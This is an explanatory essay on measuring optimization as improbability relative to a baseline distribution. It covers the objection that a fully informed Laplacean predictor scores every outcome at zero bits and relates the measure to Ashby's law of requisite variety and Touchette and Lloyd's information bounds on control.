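# Optimization relative to an observer's knowledge, and the objection from a fully informed predictor

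## How can optimization be measured by improbability?

Optimization, in the broad sense common in agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents and goals are), happens when a process moves the world toward outcomes that rank high in some ordering. Such a process is called an optimizer. Examples include a chess player, a computer program that searches for the lowest value of a function, and natural selection, which has no mind and keeps no record of a target. Dovetail, a research group in the field, briefly describes optimization on its terminology page *Optimization* as steering the future into a smaller region of the space of possible states. The group adds that researchers have not agreed on exactly what optimization is, formally or intuitively.

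One way to measure optimization is by how improbable its result was. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, Alex Altair (2023) imagines a disinterested onlooker who sees a person read a manual and then drive to a shop for an oddly shaped piece of metal. The person is mending a tractor, but the onlooker sees nothing remarkable until, some time later, a huge quantity of corn grows nearby. The onlooker could not have said how the manual would lead to corn, but can tell from the corn that somebody was steering events. Improbability, though, seems to depend on what the onlooker knows, and a predictor who knew every fact and could compute every consequence would find nothing improbable. To decide whether this measure describes the farmer or only the onlooker's ignorance, we first have to define it.

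### The ordering and the formula

The measure needs a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worse to better. The ordering allows ties and doesn't specify how much better one outcome is than another. Altair is wary of the word "preference" because it suggests a mind that holds the ranking. A space probe that rolls to the bottom of a crater moves up an ordering in which lower ground ranks higher, even though the probe doesn't want anything. The ordering also ranks states by what they are, not by what they may lead to. If the goal is to have a rock sample back on Earth, a sample sitting in a rocket before launch ranks no higher than one that blew up on the way. The measure takes the ordering as given, wherever it comes from.

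In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed counting the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the process achieved, including that outcome, and dividing by the number of possible outcomes. This fraction is the size of the target that the process hit. The base-2 logarithm of its reciprocal is the optimization power, in bits.

With eight equally likely outcomes and no ties, the best outcome is worth log₂(8/1) = 3 bits, the second best log₂(8/2) = 2 bits, the fourth best 1 bit and the worst 0 bits. A one-in-a-million result is worth 19.9 bits and a one-in-a-trillion result 39.9. Each additional bit halves the share of possibilities that are at least as good. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable even when the target is a tiny share of the possibilities. Yudkowsky gives the example of shuffling a book's letters at random, where even a trillion shuffles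 would be far too few to yield a play as good as Shakespeare's.

Counting works only if every outcome has the same weight. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, drop that restriction by giving the outcomes a default distribution, that is, a probability for each outcome in the case where nobody acts or somebody takes a default action. Another name for it is the baseline distribution. The formula becomes

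OP(*x*) = −log₂ *P*(an outcome at least as good as *x*)

where *P* is the baseline distribution. Yudkowsky's count is the special case in which *P* treats all outcomes alike, and his post already allows for a weighted measure over the outcomes.

The weights can matter a great deal. In an example from the discussion under MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's post, a robot tidies a room that can be in only two states, tidy or untidy. Counting the states would give the robot 1 bit. But suppose its builder is nearly certain that the room would have stayed untidy without it, and puts the chance of a tidy room at 1 in 2,048. The robot then earns 11 bits. (A baseline probability of zero would make the figure infinite, so the builder has to leave some chance, however slight.)

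The formula uses the probability of doing *at least as well* as the actual outcome, not the probability of that exact outcome. Altair shows the difference with three fair coins and an ordering that ranks results by the number of heads. Each of the eight possible sequences has a probability of 1/8, but their scores differ. Three heads scores the full 3 bits because no other sequence does as well. Four sequences contain at least two heads, so a result with exactly two scores 1 bit. Seven contain at least one head, so a result with exactly one scores about 0.2 bits. All eight do at least as well as three tails, so three tails scores 0 bits.

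The low end of this scale is awkward because an outcome in the middle of the ranking scores 1 bit, even though chance does at least that well half the time. Altair expects differences to be more useful than absolute values. A system that moves from the fourth-best of eight states to the second-best gains 1 bit, one that moves back loses 1 bit, and one that stays in the same state scores zero.

### What the bits leave out

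The number of bits does not depend on how much is at stake. Yudkowsky describes a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. If both settings are equally likely beforehand, forcing the switch to the setting that saves the world counts as one bit of optimization, the same as turning a coin heads up.

The number of bits also doesn't measure effort. A reader of Yudkowsky's post compared two landscapes of the same size, one with a single hill and one with many. Reaching the highest point may count for the same number of bits in both, although walking uphill is enough to get there in the first and may leave a walker stuck on a minor summit in the second. Yudkowsky replied that this concerns how hard a search is for a particular kind of searcher, which he was not trying to measure. That seems a reasonable distinction, but it means that an outcome can score many bits without being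 an impressive achievement.

Yudkowsky connects the measure to Bayesian reasoning by saying that a highly optimized event is strong evidence that an optimizer produced it. Another commenter objected that the strength of the evidence depends on comparing the event's probability if there was an optimizer with its probability if there was none, and that the formula gives only something like the second. Suppose any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome, which chance alone would match or beat about once in 1,024 tries, would then be evidence *against* an optimizer. The objection is correct. The measure still shows how far up the ordering an outcome lies, but inferring an optimizer from a high reading requires further assumptions about what optimizers tend to achieve.

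### Why bits add

Suppose an optimizer works on two independent puzzles, each with eight equally likely states, and leaves one in its second-best state and the other in its best. Let a joint outcome count as at least as good only if it is at least as good on both puzzles. The baseline probability of that is 2/8 × 1/8 = 1/32, which gives 5 bits. Separately, the puzzles earn 2 bits and 3 bits. The sums agree because the probabilities of independent events multiply, and a logarithm turns multiplication into addition:

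−log₂(*p*₁ × *p*₂) = −log₂ *p*₁ − log₂ *p*₂

Adding the bits for each part gives the wrong total when the parts are not independent. If two coins are soldered together so that they always land alike, the baseline probability of two heads is 1/2, so that outcome counts as 1 bit of optimization instead of the 2 bits it would count as with independent coins. A comment on MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's post proposes a formula for this overlap. It divides the probability of doing at least as well on both parts together by the product of the separate probabilities, then averages the logarithm of that ratio over the outcomes. For independent parts, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. When the soldered coins land heads, the ratio is 1/2 divided by 1/4, or 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1, which is the number of bits the sum overcounts.

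The number of bits also depends on how outcomes are ordered. Suppose three free coins land heads, heads, tails. If sequences are compared coin by coin, only this one and three heads do at least as well, so the result earns 2 bits, one for each head. If they are compared by total number of heads, it earns 1 bit, as above. The coin-by-coin rule therefore preserves addition, but it cannot rank heads-heads-tails against tails-heads-heads. Altair requires an ordering that can compare any two states, because otherwise one could not always tell whether to credit a process with getting past a given state.

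Because bits add, their total also grows with use. The chess computer Deep Blue has to optimize each game afresh, although, as Yudkowsky observes, its programmers only had to build it once. A running total therefore depends on both how strong an optimizer is and how many chances it had to act. Dovetail reserves the phrase "optimization power" for optimization per unit of time, by analogy with power and energy in physics. Here the phrase means the number of bits itself, as it does for Yudkowsky and for MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel.

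### From outcomes to actions

An action may lead to any of several outcomes, and its result may owe something to luck. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel therefore rate an action by the average number of bits it can expect to earn:

OP(*a*) = Σ *p*ₐ(*x*) × OP(*x*)

Here the sum runs over all outcomes *x*. The baseline distribution *P* determines how many bits each outcome is worth, and *p*ₐ(*x*) is the probability of outcome *x* if one takes action *a*.

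With the eight equally likely outcomes, an action that guarantees the second-best outcome scores 2 bits. An action with a three-quarters chance of the best outcome and a one-quarter chance of the worst scores 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 0 = 2.25 bits. An action that changes nothing, so that *p*ₐ equals the baseline, still scores about 1.09 bits because a random draw sometimes lands high in the ranking, so a score of 1 bit here is not evidence of steering.

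The comparison between the sure thing and the gamble shows a limit of the averaged version. The gamble scores a quarter of a bit higher, but the ordering doesn't include how bad the worst outcome is, and someone who dreaded that outcome would take the sure thing. Choosing between gambles requires a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much better it is than others. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to build one into the measure by weighting each outcome by how much better it is than the worst. They were dissatisfied because adding an imaginary catastrophe with zero probability changes the score of real outcomes, and they left the problem open.

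Yudkowsky had sketched another method for cases where the utilities are known. It rates a plan by how improbably high its expected utility is among all the plans one might have picked. The baseline is a probability distribution over plans, so anyone using the method must specify how likely each plan was before the choice.

### What kind of probability the baseline is

This arithmetic works for any *P* that satisfies the axioms of probability. Probabilities must not be negative, the whole space must have probability 1, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes must add. Beyond these requirements, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains, the axioms don't determine which probabilities to start from. Even length or volume satisfies them once the total is scaled to 1. The formula therefore doesn't specify what *P* refers to, and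 the literature on optimization uses "probability" in at least three ways.

*P* may be a credence, the probability an observer actually assigns given what they know. The builder of the tidying robot had a credence of 1/2,048 that the room would be tidy without it, which gives the 11 bits. A flatmate who thinks there is an even chance that a cleaner will come would have a credence of about 1/2, and would give the robot 1 bit for the same tidy room.

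*P* may instead be a frequency. Suppose someone leaves the messy room without the robot 1,000 times and finds it tidy afterwards 10 times. The frequency is 1 in 100, and the robot is credited with 6.6 bits, whatever the builder or the flatmate believed. A commenter on MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's post recommends a similar test to anyone uneasy about imagined alternatives. They suggest setting up the messy room and recording what happens with the robot, then setting it up the same way and recording what happens without it.

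*P* may also be a measure that somebody stipulates over the possibilities, for example by giving "tidy" and "untidy" half each. This again yields 1 bit, but the stipulated figure would change only if someone chose another measure, whereas the flatmate's would change if the flatmate learned that the cleaner was ill.

Writers on optimization often move between these senses without saying so. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel introduce their default distribution as a set of beliefs, but in the reply about the messy room it becomes the record of an experiment. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) defines an optimizer as a mathematical map that takes a level of power, a target and an initial distribution over states of the world, and returns a new distribution. At zero power the map returns the initial distribution unchanged, so that distribution acts much like a baseline. The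 paper calls it a "prior", which usually suggests somebody's beliefs, but the mathematics works equally well if nobody holds them.

Yudkowsky's post uses probability in more than one of these senses. He speaks of the chance that a random selection from the space of outcomes would do equally well, which sounds like a stipulated measure. He also describes the baseline as the probabilities "in the absence of optimization", and he uses the language of credence when he explains the resulting number as how surprised "you" would be by the event if you assumed no optimization processes were around.

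The phrase "in the absence of optimization" specifies which hypothesis to adopt, but not whose probabilities to use under it. The builder and the flatmate can both suppose that there is no robot and still disagree about the room by 10 bits, because they differ over the cleaner. Yudkowsky notes that a solution obvious to a human seems probable to that human and so gets little credit, even if a chimpanzee would hardly ever find it. A similar difficulty arises with Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 definition of probability, which counts cases about which "we" are equally uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks who "we" are, since different people may be equally undecided about different things.

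## Why does the measure fall to zero for a predictor who knows everything?

If the baseline is an observer's credence, an outcome's score can change as the observer learns more, even though the outcome stays the same. Two centuries ago, Laplace described the extreme case, an observer who has nothing left to learn.

### Laplace's predictor

Laplace (1902), in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, the English translation of an 1814 essay, argues that even the most trivial event follows from the laws of nature as strictly as the motion of the sun does, and that the present state of the universe is the effect of the state before it and the cause of the state after it. He then imagines an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of everything in it at a single instant, and can work out what follows. For this intelligence, a fully informed predictor, "nothing would be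 uncertain", and the future would be as plain as the past. It needs both abilities because an observer who had all the facts but couldn't compute their consequences might still be unsure of a great deal.

Laplace saw a faint likeness of this intelligence in astronomy. The comet of 1456 had spread terror through Europe. Edmond Halley later recognised it as the comet of 1531, 1607 and 1682 and predicted that it would return around the start of 1759, and Alexis Clairaut calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path. The comet had been just as regular in 1456, but people knew less about it then. Laplace thought that a single molecule of air follows a path as fixed as a planet's, and that the only difference between them comes from our ignorance.

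He concludes that probability is relative partly to this ignorance and partly to our knowledge. His example has three urns, one containing only black balls and the other two only white ones, and somebody is about to draw from urn C. A person who doesn't know which urn is which gives black a probability of 1/3. A person who knows that urn A holds white balls gives it 1/2, and a person who knows that A and B both hold white balls is certain of black. If black is the preferred colour and a black ball is drawn, the formula for optimization power gives 1.6 bits, 1 bit or 0 bits for the same draw, depending on whose probability is the baseline.

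### The objection in steps

The post *[ASoT] Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* raises this as a problem for the idea that optimizing means pushing the world into improbable states. Astronomers can predict an asteroid's path years in advance, so how improbable was its collision? Many readers would call Elon Musk a powerful optimizer, yet a strong enough predictor would not have been surprised when Tesla and SpaceX succeeded. In full, the argument runs as follows:

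1. The optimization power of an outcome is minus the base-2 logarithm of the baseline probability of an outcome at least as good.
2. The baseline probabilities are the credences of some observer.
3. In a deterministic world, the fully informed predictor gives a credence of 1 to whatever outcome is going to occur.
4. Every outcome is at least as good as itself, so this predictor also gives a credence of 1 to an outcome at least as good as the one that occurs.
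5. The logarithm of 1 is 0.

Therefore, relative to the fully informed predictor, every outcome has an optimization power of 0 bits, whatever brought it about.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The third premise assumes determinism. If the laws of nature left some events to chance, even a predictor with all the facts would still be somewhat uncertain. The second premise is easier to question, because the formula doesn't require the baseline to be anybody's credence. In any case, Yudkowsky tells his observer to suppose that no optimizer is around.

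Another limit of the argument is that it gives the score relative to only one observer. A later question in the post is whether optimization is in the world at all or only in our picture of it. Concluding that it is not in the world requires the further premise that if optimization were a real feature of a process, an observer could not make it vanish by learning more.

Altair's draft discusses a closely related objection. If a system did reach a particular state, he writes, then in some sense that state "had probability 1", and the system pushed against no probability. He answers that we rarely mean this by probability. When a coin lands heads, nobody concludes that heads was certain all along and that giving it 50% was a mistake.

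Using the probabilities from before the coin toss works well against hindsight, where someone is certain of the result only because they have seen it. But the fully informed predictor was already certain before the toss, so the earlier probability is also 1.

Altair accepts that the score depends on what one assumes. He sets his example of probes rolling together at the bottom of a crater on a foggy planet, because the outcome surprises only someone who doesn't know the crater is there. For a rocket that brings samples back to Earth, he offers several baselines. One could treat every position in the region of space around the two planets as equally likely, or every outcome that releases the energy in the fuel, or every orbit that has that energy and passes through the launch site. He says that the more one assumes is known about a system, the less surprising an optimized outcome will be.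 A single piece of information can increase surprise (a traveller who hears that a bridge has closed will be more surprised to arrive on time), but no outcome surprises a predictor who knows everything.

### One drive and five observers

Suppose a driver takes a passenger to the airport through ten junctions with three exits each. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible routes. The driver must take one particular exit at seven of the junctions but can take any exit at the other three, so 3³ = 27 routes reach the airport. The ordering has two ranks, with arriving above not arriving, and the driver arrives.

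| Whose probabilities serve as the baseline | Probability of arriving | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who treats every exit as equally likely | 27/59,049 = 1/2,187 | 11.1 bits |
| Someone who knows that four of the seven crucial turns went right, and treats the rest as random | 1/27 | 4.8 bits |
| Someone who expects the driver to get each crucial turn right nine times in ten | 0.48 | 1.1 bits |
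| A passenger who is 99% sure of arriving | 0.99 | 0.014 bits |
| The fully informed predictor | 1 | 0 bits |

The car takes the same route in every row. In the first row, each of the seven crucial turns contributes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and knowing four of them in advance removes four of those contributions. A passenger who knows the driver well can be 99% sure of arriving without being able to predict any of the turns.

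Altair prefers differences between states to absolute scores, but the difference is also zero for a predictor who knows everything. The car begins in the lower rank and ends in the higher one. The predictor assigns probability 1 to the car ending the drive at least as high as either rank, so both states score 0 bits and the gain is 0.

### Why omniscience is not needed

The last two rows of the table differ by only 0.014 bits. The driver scores well against random turns, but almost all of that score disappears when the baseline is an ordinary passenger's predictions. This is not specific to the example.

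An observer is calibrated if things they give probability *p* happen a fraction *p* of the time. If a calibrated observer takes the optimizer into account, and their actual credences are the baseline, the expected score is at most 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits, however strong the optimizer is.

To see why, write *T*(*x*) for the observer's credence in an outcome at least as good as *x*, so that *x* scores −log₂ *T*(*x*) bits. An outcome scores *s* bits or more only if *T*(*x*) is no greater than 2⁻ˢ. Collect all the outcomes that meet this condition and call the worst of them *w*. Every outcome in the collection is at least as good as *w*, so their combined probability is no greater than *T*(*w*), which is itself no greater than 2⁻ˢ. (If there are infinitely many outcomes there may be no worst one, but one can approach the same result as a limit.) Therefore

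*P*(score ≥ *s*) ≤ 2⁻ˢ

A calibrated observer will see a score of 1 bit or more at most half the time, 2 bits or more at most a quarter of the time, and 10 bits or more at most once in 1,024 times. The average of a quantity that is never negative equals the area under the curve of these probabilities, which gives

E[score] = ∫₀^∞ *P*(score ≥ *s*) d*s* ≤ ∫₀^∞ 2⁻ˢ d*s* = 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 bits

*T*(*x*) is a p-value, and the bound holds because p-values are seldom small when the hypothesis being tested is true.

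The expected score approaches 1.44 bits only when there are many outcomes, none of them is very likely and few of them tie. With eight equally likely outcomes, it is 1.09 bits, the same as the earlier score for an action that changed nothing. If a goal can only be reached or missed, an observer who gives success a probability of *p* expects a score of −*p* log₂ *p*, which never exceeds 0.53 bits.

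This derivation doesn't depend on the optimizer's strength. A better driver arrives more often, but a calibrated observer's credence in arrival rises to match. Suppose the driver makes the trip 1,000 times and arrives 990 times. Those arrivals add up to about 11,000 bits measured against random turns, but only about 14 measured against the credences of the passenger, who was 99% sure each time. An observer whose actual credences gave the driver 11 bits every morning would be assigning a probability of 1 in 2,187 to something that happens nearly every day.

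So if an optimizer reliably earns a high score, the baseline must leave out something that a calibrated observer who knows about the optimizer would take into account. The obvious candidate is the optimizer itself.

### Leaving the optimizer out

Yudkowsky's phrase "in the absence of optimization" already suggests this reply. A LessWrong wiki summary, reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, is more explicit, since its method is to calculate how improbable it is that the goals would be fulfilled if the process "were not present". A commenter on *[ASoT] Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* answers the objection in the same way. A powerful predictor can foresee what an optimizer will achieve, but the optimizer still has to achieve it, and the world ends up closer to the states it favours than it would without the optimizer.

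This reply works for ordinary observers. The passenger's 99% estimate took the driver's skill into account. If the passenger instead imagines the car taking turns with nobody competent at the wheel, the probability of arriving drops to about 1 in 2,187, and the measure is again 11.1 bits.

The fully informed predictor, however, also knows everything else. Suppose we replace the driver with an empty seat, or with a stranger who doesn't know the way, and tell the predictor exactly what the replacement is. The laws of nature and the rest of the world then determine what happens, and the predictor can compute it. It is left with only one possible route, rather than the thousands that the passenger thinks the car might have taken.

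Let *x* be the actual outcome and *a* the outcome without the optimizer. The predictor's baseline gives *a* a probability of 1 and everything else a probability of 0. There are then only two possible scores:

- If *a* is at least as good as *x*, the baseline probability of doing at least as well as *x* is 1, and the score is −log₂ 1 = 0 bits.
- If *a* is worse than *x*, that probability is 0, and the score is −log₂ 0, which is infinite.

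Suppose the predictor knows exactly what would happen without the driver. If the car would stay at the kerb and the passenger would miss the flight, the driver scores infinitely many bits. If the passenger's sister would drive instead and reach the airport, the driver scores 0. Ranking more outcomes still gives only infinity or 0. With eight ranks, if the outcome without the driver is in third place, the top two ranks score infinity and the other six score 0.

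The predictor can therefore still tell whether the optimizer made things better, and the commenter is right that foresight does not make the improvement any less real. But the score no longer measures how strong the optimizer is. The driver who picks seven correct turns gets the same infinite score as someone who props open a door that would otherwise have swung shut. Two such successes together score no higher than one, and the difference between two infinite scores is undefined.

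The comparison also credits many things at once. Without fuel the car wouldn't have reached the airport either, so the fuel is credited with infinitely many bits, just as the driver is. Another comment under the same post accepts this sort of result for credit in general. In a chain of ten links, each link is wholly responsible for holding the chain together, so the responsibility adds up to 1,000%. That may be acceptable for responsibility, but it makes the comparison a poor way to distinguish the driver from the fuel.

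The meaning of "absent" is also unclear for someone who knows everything. The post has a parable about imagining that a storm in Texas had not happened. An ancient Greek can easily imagine this by supposing that Zeus was less angry. A weather expert who saw the storm coming three days ahead would also have to change the recent weather in neighbouring states. A superintelligence can only answer that there had to be a storm. Similarly, removing the driver from the car in a deterministic world requires a different past or a break in the laws of nature. There are many ways to do either, and some put the sister at the wheel while others leave the seat empty. One could weight several alternatives, but the predictor's knowledge of the actual world doesn't determine the weights.

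The formula gives a finite positive score only if the baseline probability is strictly between 0 and 1. The baseline must therefore allow for outcomes at least as good as the actual one and for worse ones. Complete knowledge of the actual world, or of a single alternative to it, doesn't provide this range of outcomes. To get one, something must remain unknown or someone must choose to let it vary.

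### The exchange about checkers

Readers encountered this difficulty as soon as the measure appeared, in the comments under *Measuring Optimization Power*. Replying to the reader who compared a landscape of one hill with one of many, Yudkowsky mentioned a recent program that plays provably correct checkers from the standard starting position. That line of argument, he wrote, seemed to imply that playing checkers needs no optimization power, since one can solve the game "as deterministically as water running downhill".

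One reader objected that it would be very odd to call something an optimization problem only while we don't have the solution. Another asked at what point between flowing water and firing neurons a process becomes simple and deterministic, since humans would also look basic to a smart enough mind. Yudkowsky then clarified that he considered the checkers program an optimizer, and the most powerful one possible for that game, though not necessarily the most efficient. He said it was "entirely irrelevant" that the program was deterministic or provably correct.

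He is right if the baseline is stipulated, such as moves picked at random from the legal ones. Random moves would seldom do as well as the program, and no proof about the program changes how often they would. But his post explains the number as how surprised someone would be, and a score against random moves doesn't measure that. For a spectator who has read the proof and uses their actual credences, the program's success scores 0 bits because it is no surprise.

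The measure falls to zero because the predictor already knows the result. Determinism only ensures that there is a definite result to know. The program was just as deterministic before anyone had proved its play correct, and its results could still surprise people then.

### Could such a predictor exist?

One possible reply to the objection is that a fully informed predictor could not exist, and there are serious arguments for this. Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. If someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. The box is deterministic and easy to build. If Laplace's intelligence were in the same world and had to reveal its prediction to the box, the prediction would be wrong every time. More data and faster computation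 wouldn't help, because the box acts in response to the prediction. Ismael traces the puzzle to a 1965 paper by the philosopher Michael Scriven and, in a similar form, to earlier work by Karl Popper.

According to Ismael, the intelligence can fail even if determinism is true, because only the *total* state of the world fixes the future, and nobody inside the world can know that state. In Newtonian physics, any list of past events, however long, is compatible with another body that isn't on the list and whose pull changes what happens next. A predictor would have to know that the list was complete, and adding items never establishes that. In special relativity, no influence travels faster than light, so the causes of tomorrow's events always include some that lie outside the causal past of anything here today. The prediction is also among the causes of what the box does, so the predictor would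 first have to predict its own prediction, then revise it in light of that, and so on without end.

David Wolpert, a computer scientist at NASA, reached a related limit more abstractly. According to Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, he uses the term "inference device" for anything that answers questions about its universe, which includes measuring instruments and computers and may include people. He proves that there are some quantities no such device inside the universe can determine. The proof assumes almost nothing about the laws of physics, sets no limit on computing power, and relies on a variant of the liar paradox. If the predictor is asked whether it will answer something other than "yes" to this very question, both "yes" and "no" are false.

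Scott Aaronson, another computer scientist, told the magazine that a limit of this kind had always seemed pretty obvious to him and that he doubted Laplace would have disagreed. Laplace's essay partly supports Aaronson, since Laplace wrote that the human mind will always remain infinitely far from the intelligence he describes.

These results apply to predictors who are part of the world they predict. But the objection concerns the formula's value when the observer's information is complete, and that observer can be an imagined one who watches from outside and never affects anything. Ismael grants that prediction from without "is straightforward", because anyone who has the total state of a deterministic universe can calculate its whole history.

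The limits on prediction also don't apply in the cases where the measure would need them. The box defeats only the predictor whose prediction it receives, and a bystander who overhears that prediction knows which light will flash. Ismael notes that people can almost ignore such interference when they forecast the tides in New Zealand, but that it matters a great deal in elections and on the stock market, where forecasts change what people do. A driver who heads for the airport regardless of what a passenger predicts is more like the tide. If the driver's score depended on this interference, it might change with whether the predictor spoke, which has nothing to do with how well the driver steers.

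The passenger is an ordinary inhabitant of the world, with no access to its total state and no special powers of calculation. The 1.44-bit bound requires only that the observer is calibrated and takes the optimizer into account, and it would hold even in a nondeterministic world. If we rule out the fully informed predictor and use the passenger instead, the driver's score rises from 0 to 0.014 bits.

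## How can a result be predictable when the actions are not?

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines visiting a distant city, where a local friend offers to drive him to the airport. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on at any junction, but he is 99% sure of arriving. His flight leaves soon, and he wouldn't get into the car if he weren't confident of getting there. He would be just as confident if the friend lived on the other side of the city and made completely different turns.

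Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, shows how much more uncertain an observer can be about the actions than about the result. If the observer assigns each possibility a probability *p*, the entropy is −Σ *p* log₂ *p* bits, which is log₂ *n* for *n* equally likely possibilities. A passenger who thinks every exit equally likely at each of ten three-way junctions has almost 16 bits of uncertainty about the route. If the same passenger is 99% sure of arriving, the uncertainty about whether they will arrive is only about 0.08 bits.

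Yudkowsky contrasts this with more familiar kinds of prediction. To predict the Solar System precisely, he says, one starts with the present positions of the major bodies and runs a model forward step by step. Simpler problems can be solved without working through each step. If a coin starts heads up and turns over once a minute, it will be heads up after a hundred minutes. The same shortcut also gives the face after 37 minutes, whereas the passenger can predict the end of the journey but not the middle, and doesn't need to know where it started.

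The passenger does need to know that the driver wants them to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough. Yudkowsky describes this knowledge of the city as a relation between the driver and the city. It is also very abstract, because the passenger can be sure of it without knowing a single street, or what the driver knows about any particular street. If the driver secretly wanted the passenger to stay another night, they would use the same skill and knowledge to drive somewhere else.

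The passenger doesn't know the streets, but knows that the turns will fit them. A much smaller system shows why this is enough to predict the result.

### A wheel with eight positions

Suppose a wheel has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and rests at 0. A jolt moves it forward 0 to 7 clicks, each equally likely. A controller then turns it back 0 to 7 clicks, and the aim is for the wheel to finish at 0.

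The controller measures the jolt and turns the wheel back by the same number of clicks. This is feedback control, which means choosing actions based on measurements to keep the result on target. An onlooker who knows how the controller works but didn't see the jolt must give each of the eight actions a probability of 1/8, so the onlooker has 3 bits of uncertainty about the action but none about where the wheel will finish.

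Now suppose the controller can't measure the jolt and always turns the wheel back three clicks. A jolt of 3 leaves the wheel at 0, a jolt of 5 leaves it at 2, and a jolt of 0 leaves it at 5. The onlooker can predict the action perfectly, but each jolt leads to a different position, so the onlooker has 3 bits of uncertainty about the result. Choosing the action at random doesn't help, because the wheel is still equally likely to finish in any position.

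| What the controller does | Uncertainty about the action | Uncertainty about the result | Information the action carries about the jolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns the wheel back by the size of the jolt | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Always turns it back three clicks | 0 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Turns it back a random number of clicks | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |

The last column gives the mutual information between the jolt and the action, which is how much learning one reduces the uncertainty about the other. The working controller and the random one each use every action one time in eight and differ only in which action follows which jolt, so someone who recorded only the actions could not tell them apart.

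The table also shows why the actions must be unpredictable. If the wheel finished at 0, anyone who knows the action can work out the jolt. An onlooker who is sure of the result must therefore be at least as uncertain about the action as about the jolt. The result is predictable because the actions vary with the jolts, but an onlooker who doesn't know the jolts can't predict the actions. For the same reason, a passenger who doesn't know the streets can't predict the driver's turns, although some turns may also be arbitrary, as at junctions where any exit will do.

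### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A controller can cancel only as many disturbances as its range of actions allows. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), called this limit the law of requisite variety. It is a central result of his *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Variety here is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states, so eight possible disturbances have a variety of 3 bits.

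The argument for the law only requires counting. Assume that under any one fixed action, different disturbances lead to different results, as they do with the wheel. A given result can then occur at most once for each action. A regulator with four actions can therefore bring no more than four disturbances to the same result, and eight disturbances must lead to at least two results. In logarithms, this becomes

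*V*(results) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(actions)

If the controller can turn the wheel back only by 0, 2, 4 or 6 clicks, the best it can do is finish at 0 after an even jolt and at 1 after an odd one. This leaves one bit of variety, the 3 bits of the jolts minus the 2 bits of the actions.

Some systems also absorb part of the disturbance passively. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page on the cybernetics site Principia Cybernetica, calls this buffering and subtracts a further term *K* for it:

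*V*(results) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(actions) − *K*

Suppose the wheel has notches that make it slip from every odd position to the even one below. The notches remove 1 bit of variety before the controller acts, so its four actions are enough to bring the wheel to 0 every time. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) gives the law without *K* and infers that a regulator with fewer states than its environment cannot neutralise every disturbance. That is true of the plain wheel but not of the notched one, so the law without *K* requires that nothing besides the regulator reduces the variety.

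In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958), Ashby relates his law to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message. The comparison is apt because a correction has to carry information about the error, which variety alone doesn't guarantee. The random controller, for example, has all eight actions available but removes none of the uncertainty.

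### Touchette and Lloyd's bound

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, two physicists then at MIT, put the controller's information into the law itself. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), they compare feedback with control that takes no measurement, which engineers call open-loop control and which is easier to think of as blind. They prove that

*H*(before) − *H*(after) ≤ *B* + *I*

where *H* is the entropy of the system being controlled. *I* is the mutual information between the system's initial state and the controller's action. *B* is the largest reduction in entropy that blind control could achieve with the same set of actions.

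For the wheel, *B* is zero because turning it by a fixed number of clicks shifts every possible position equally, which leaves the uncertainty unchanged. Removing all 3 bits therefore requires 3 bits of information. If the controller detects only whether the jolt was 4 or more, it has 1 bit. It can turn the wheel back four clicks after a large jolt and leave it alone after a small one, so the wheel always finishes between 0 and 3, with 2 bits of uncertainty left.

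The bound also applies to unreliable measurements. Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller that wants it off flips it whenever its sensor shows "on". If the sensor is wrong a tenth of the time, it provides 0.53 bits of information instead of 1, leaving 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the switch's final position.

Touchette and Lloyd's later paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), gives a short proof:

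1. Consider only the occasions on which the controller chooses some particular action. On those occasions, it does exactly what a blind controller that always chose this action would do, except that the system begins in a narrower range of states. The action can therefore remove at most *B* bits from the entropy of that narrower range.
2. Averaging over all the actions gives *H*(after, given the action) ≥ *H*(before, given the action) − *B*.
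3. Someone who doesn't know the action is on average at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does. So *H*(after) is at least as large as *H*(after, given the action).
4. The total reduction is therefore at most *B* plus the difference between *H*(before) and *H*(before, given the action). That difference is the mutual information *I*.

The same paper proves that a blind controller cannot do better by choosing at random than by sticking to its best single action. It also describes when feedback makes full use of its information. If every action removes the same amount of entropy with or without feedback, as on the wheel, this happens exactly when the final state reveals nothing about the action. Someone who finds the wheel at 0 cannot tell how far the controller turned it, just as the passenger's arrival at the airport reveals little about the route.

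Sometimes a controller needs information just to keep uncertainty about the system from growing. Touchette and Lloyd consider chaotic systems, in which small differences grow. If every available action doubles the width of the range the system might be in, the controller must learn 1 bit at each step, namely which half of the range the system is in. With less information, the uncertainty grows whatever the controller does.

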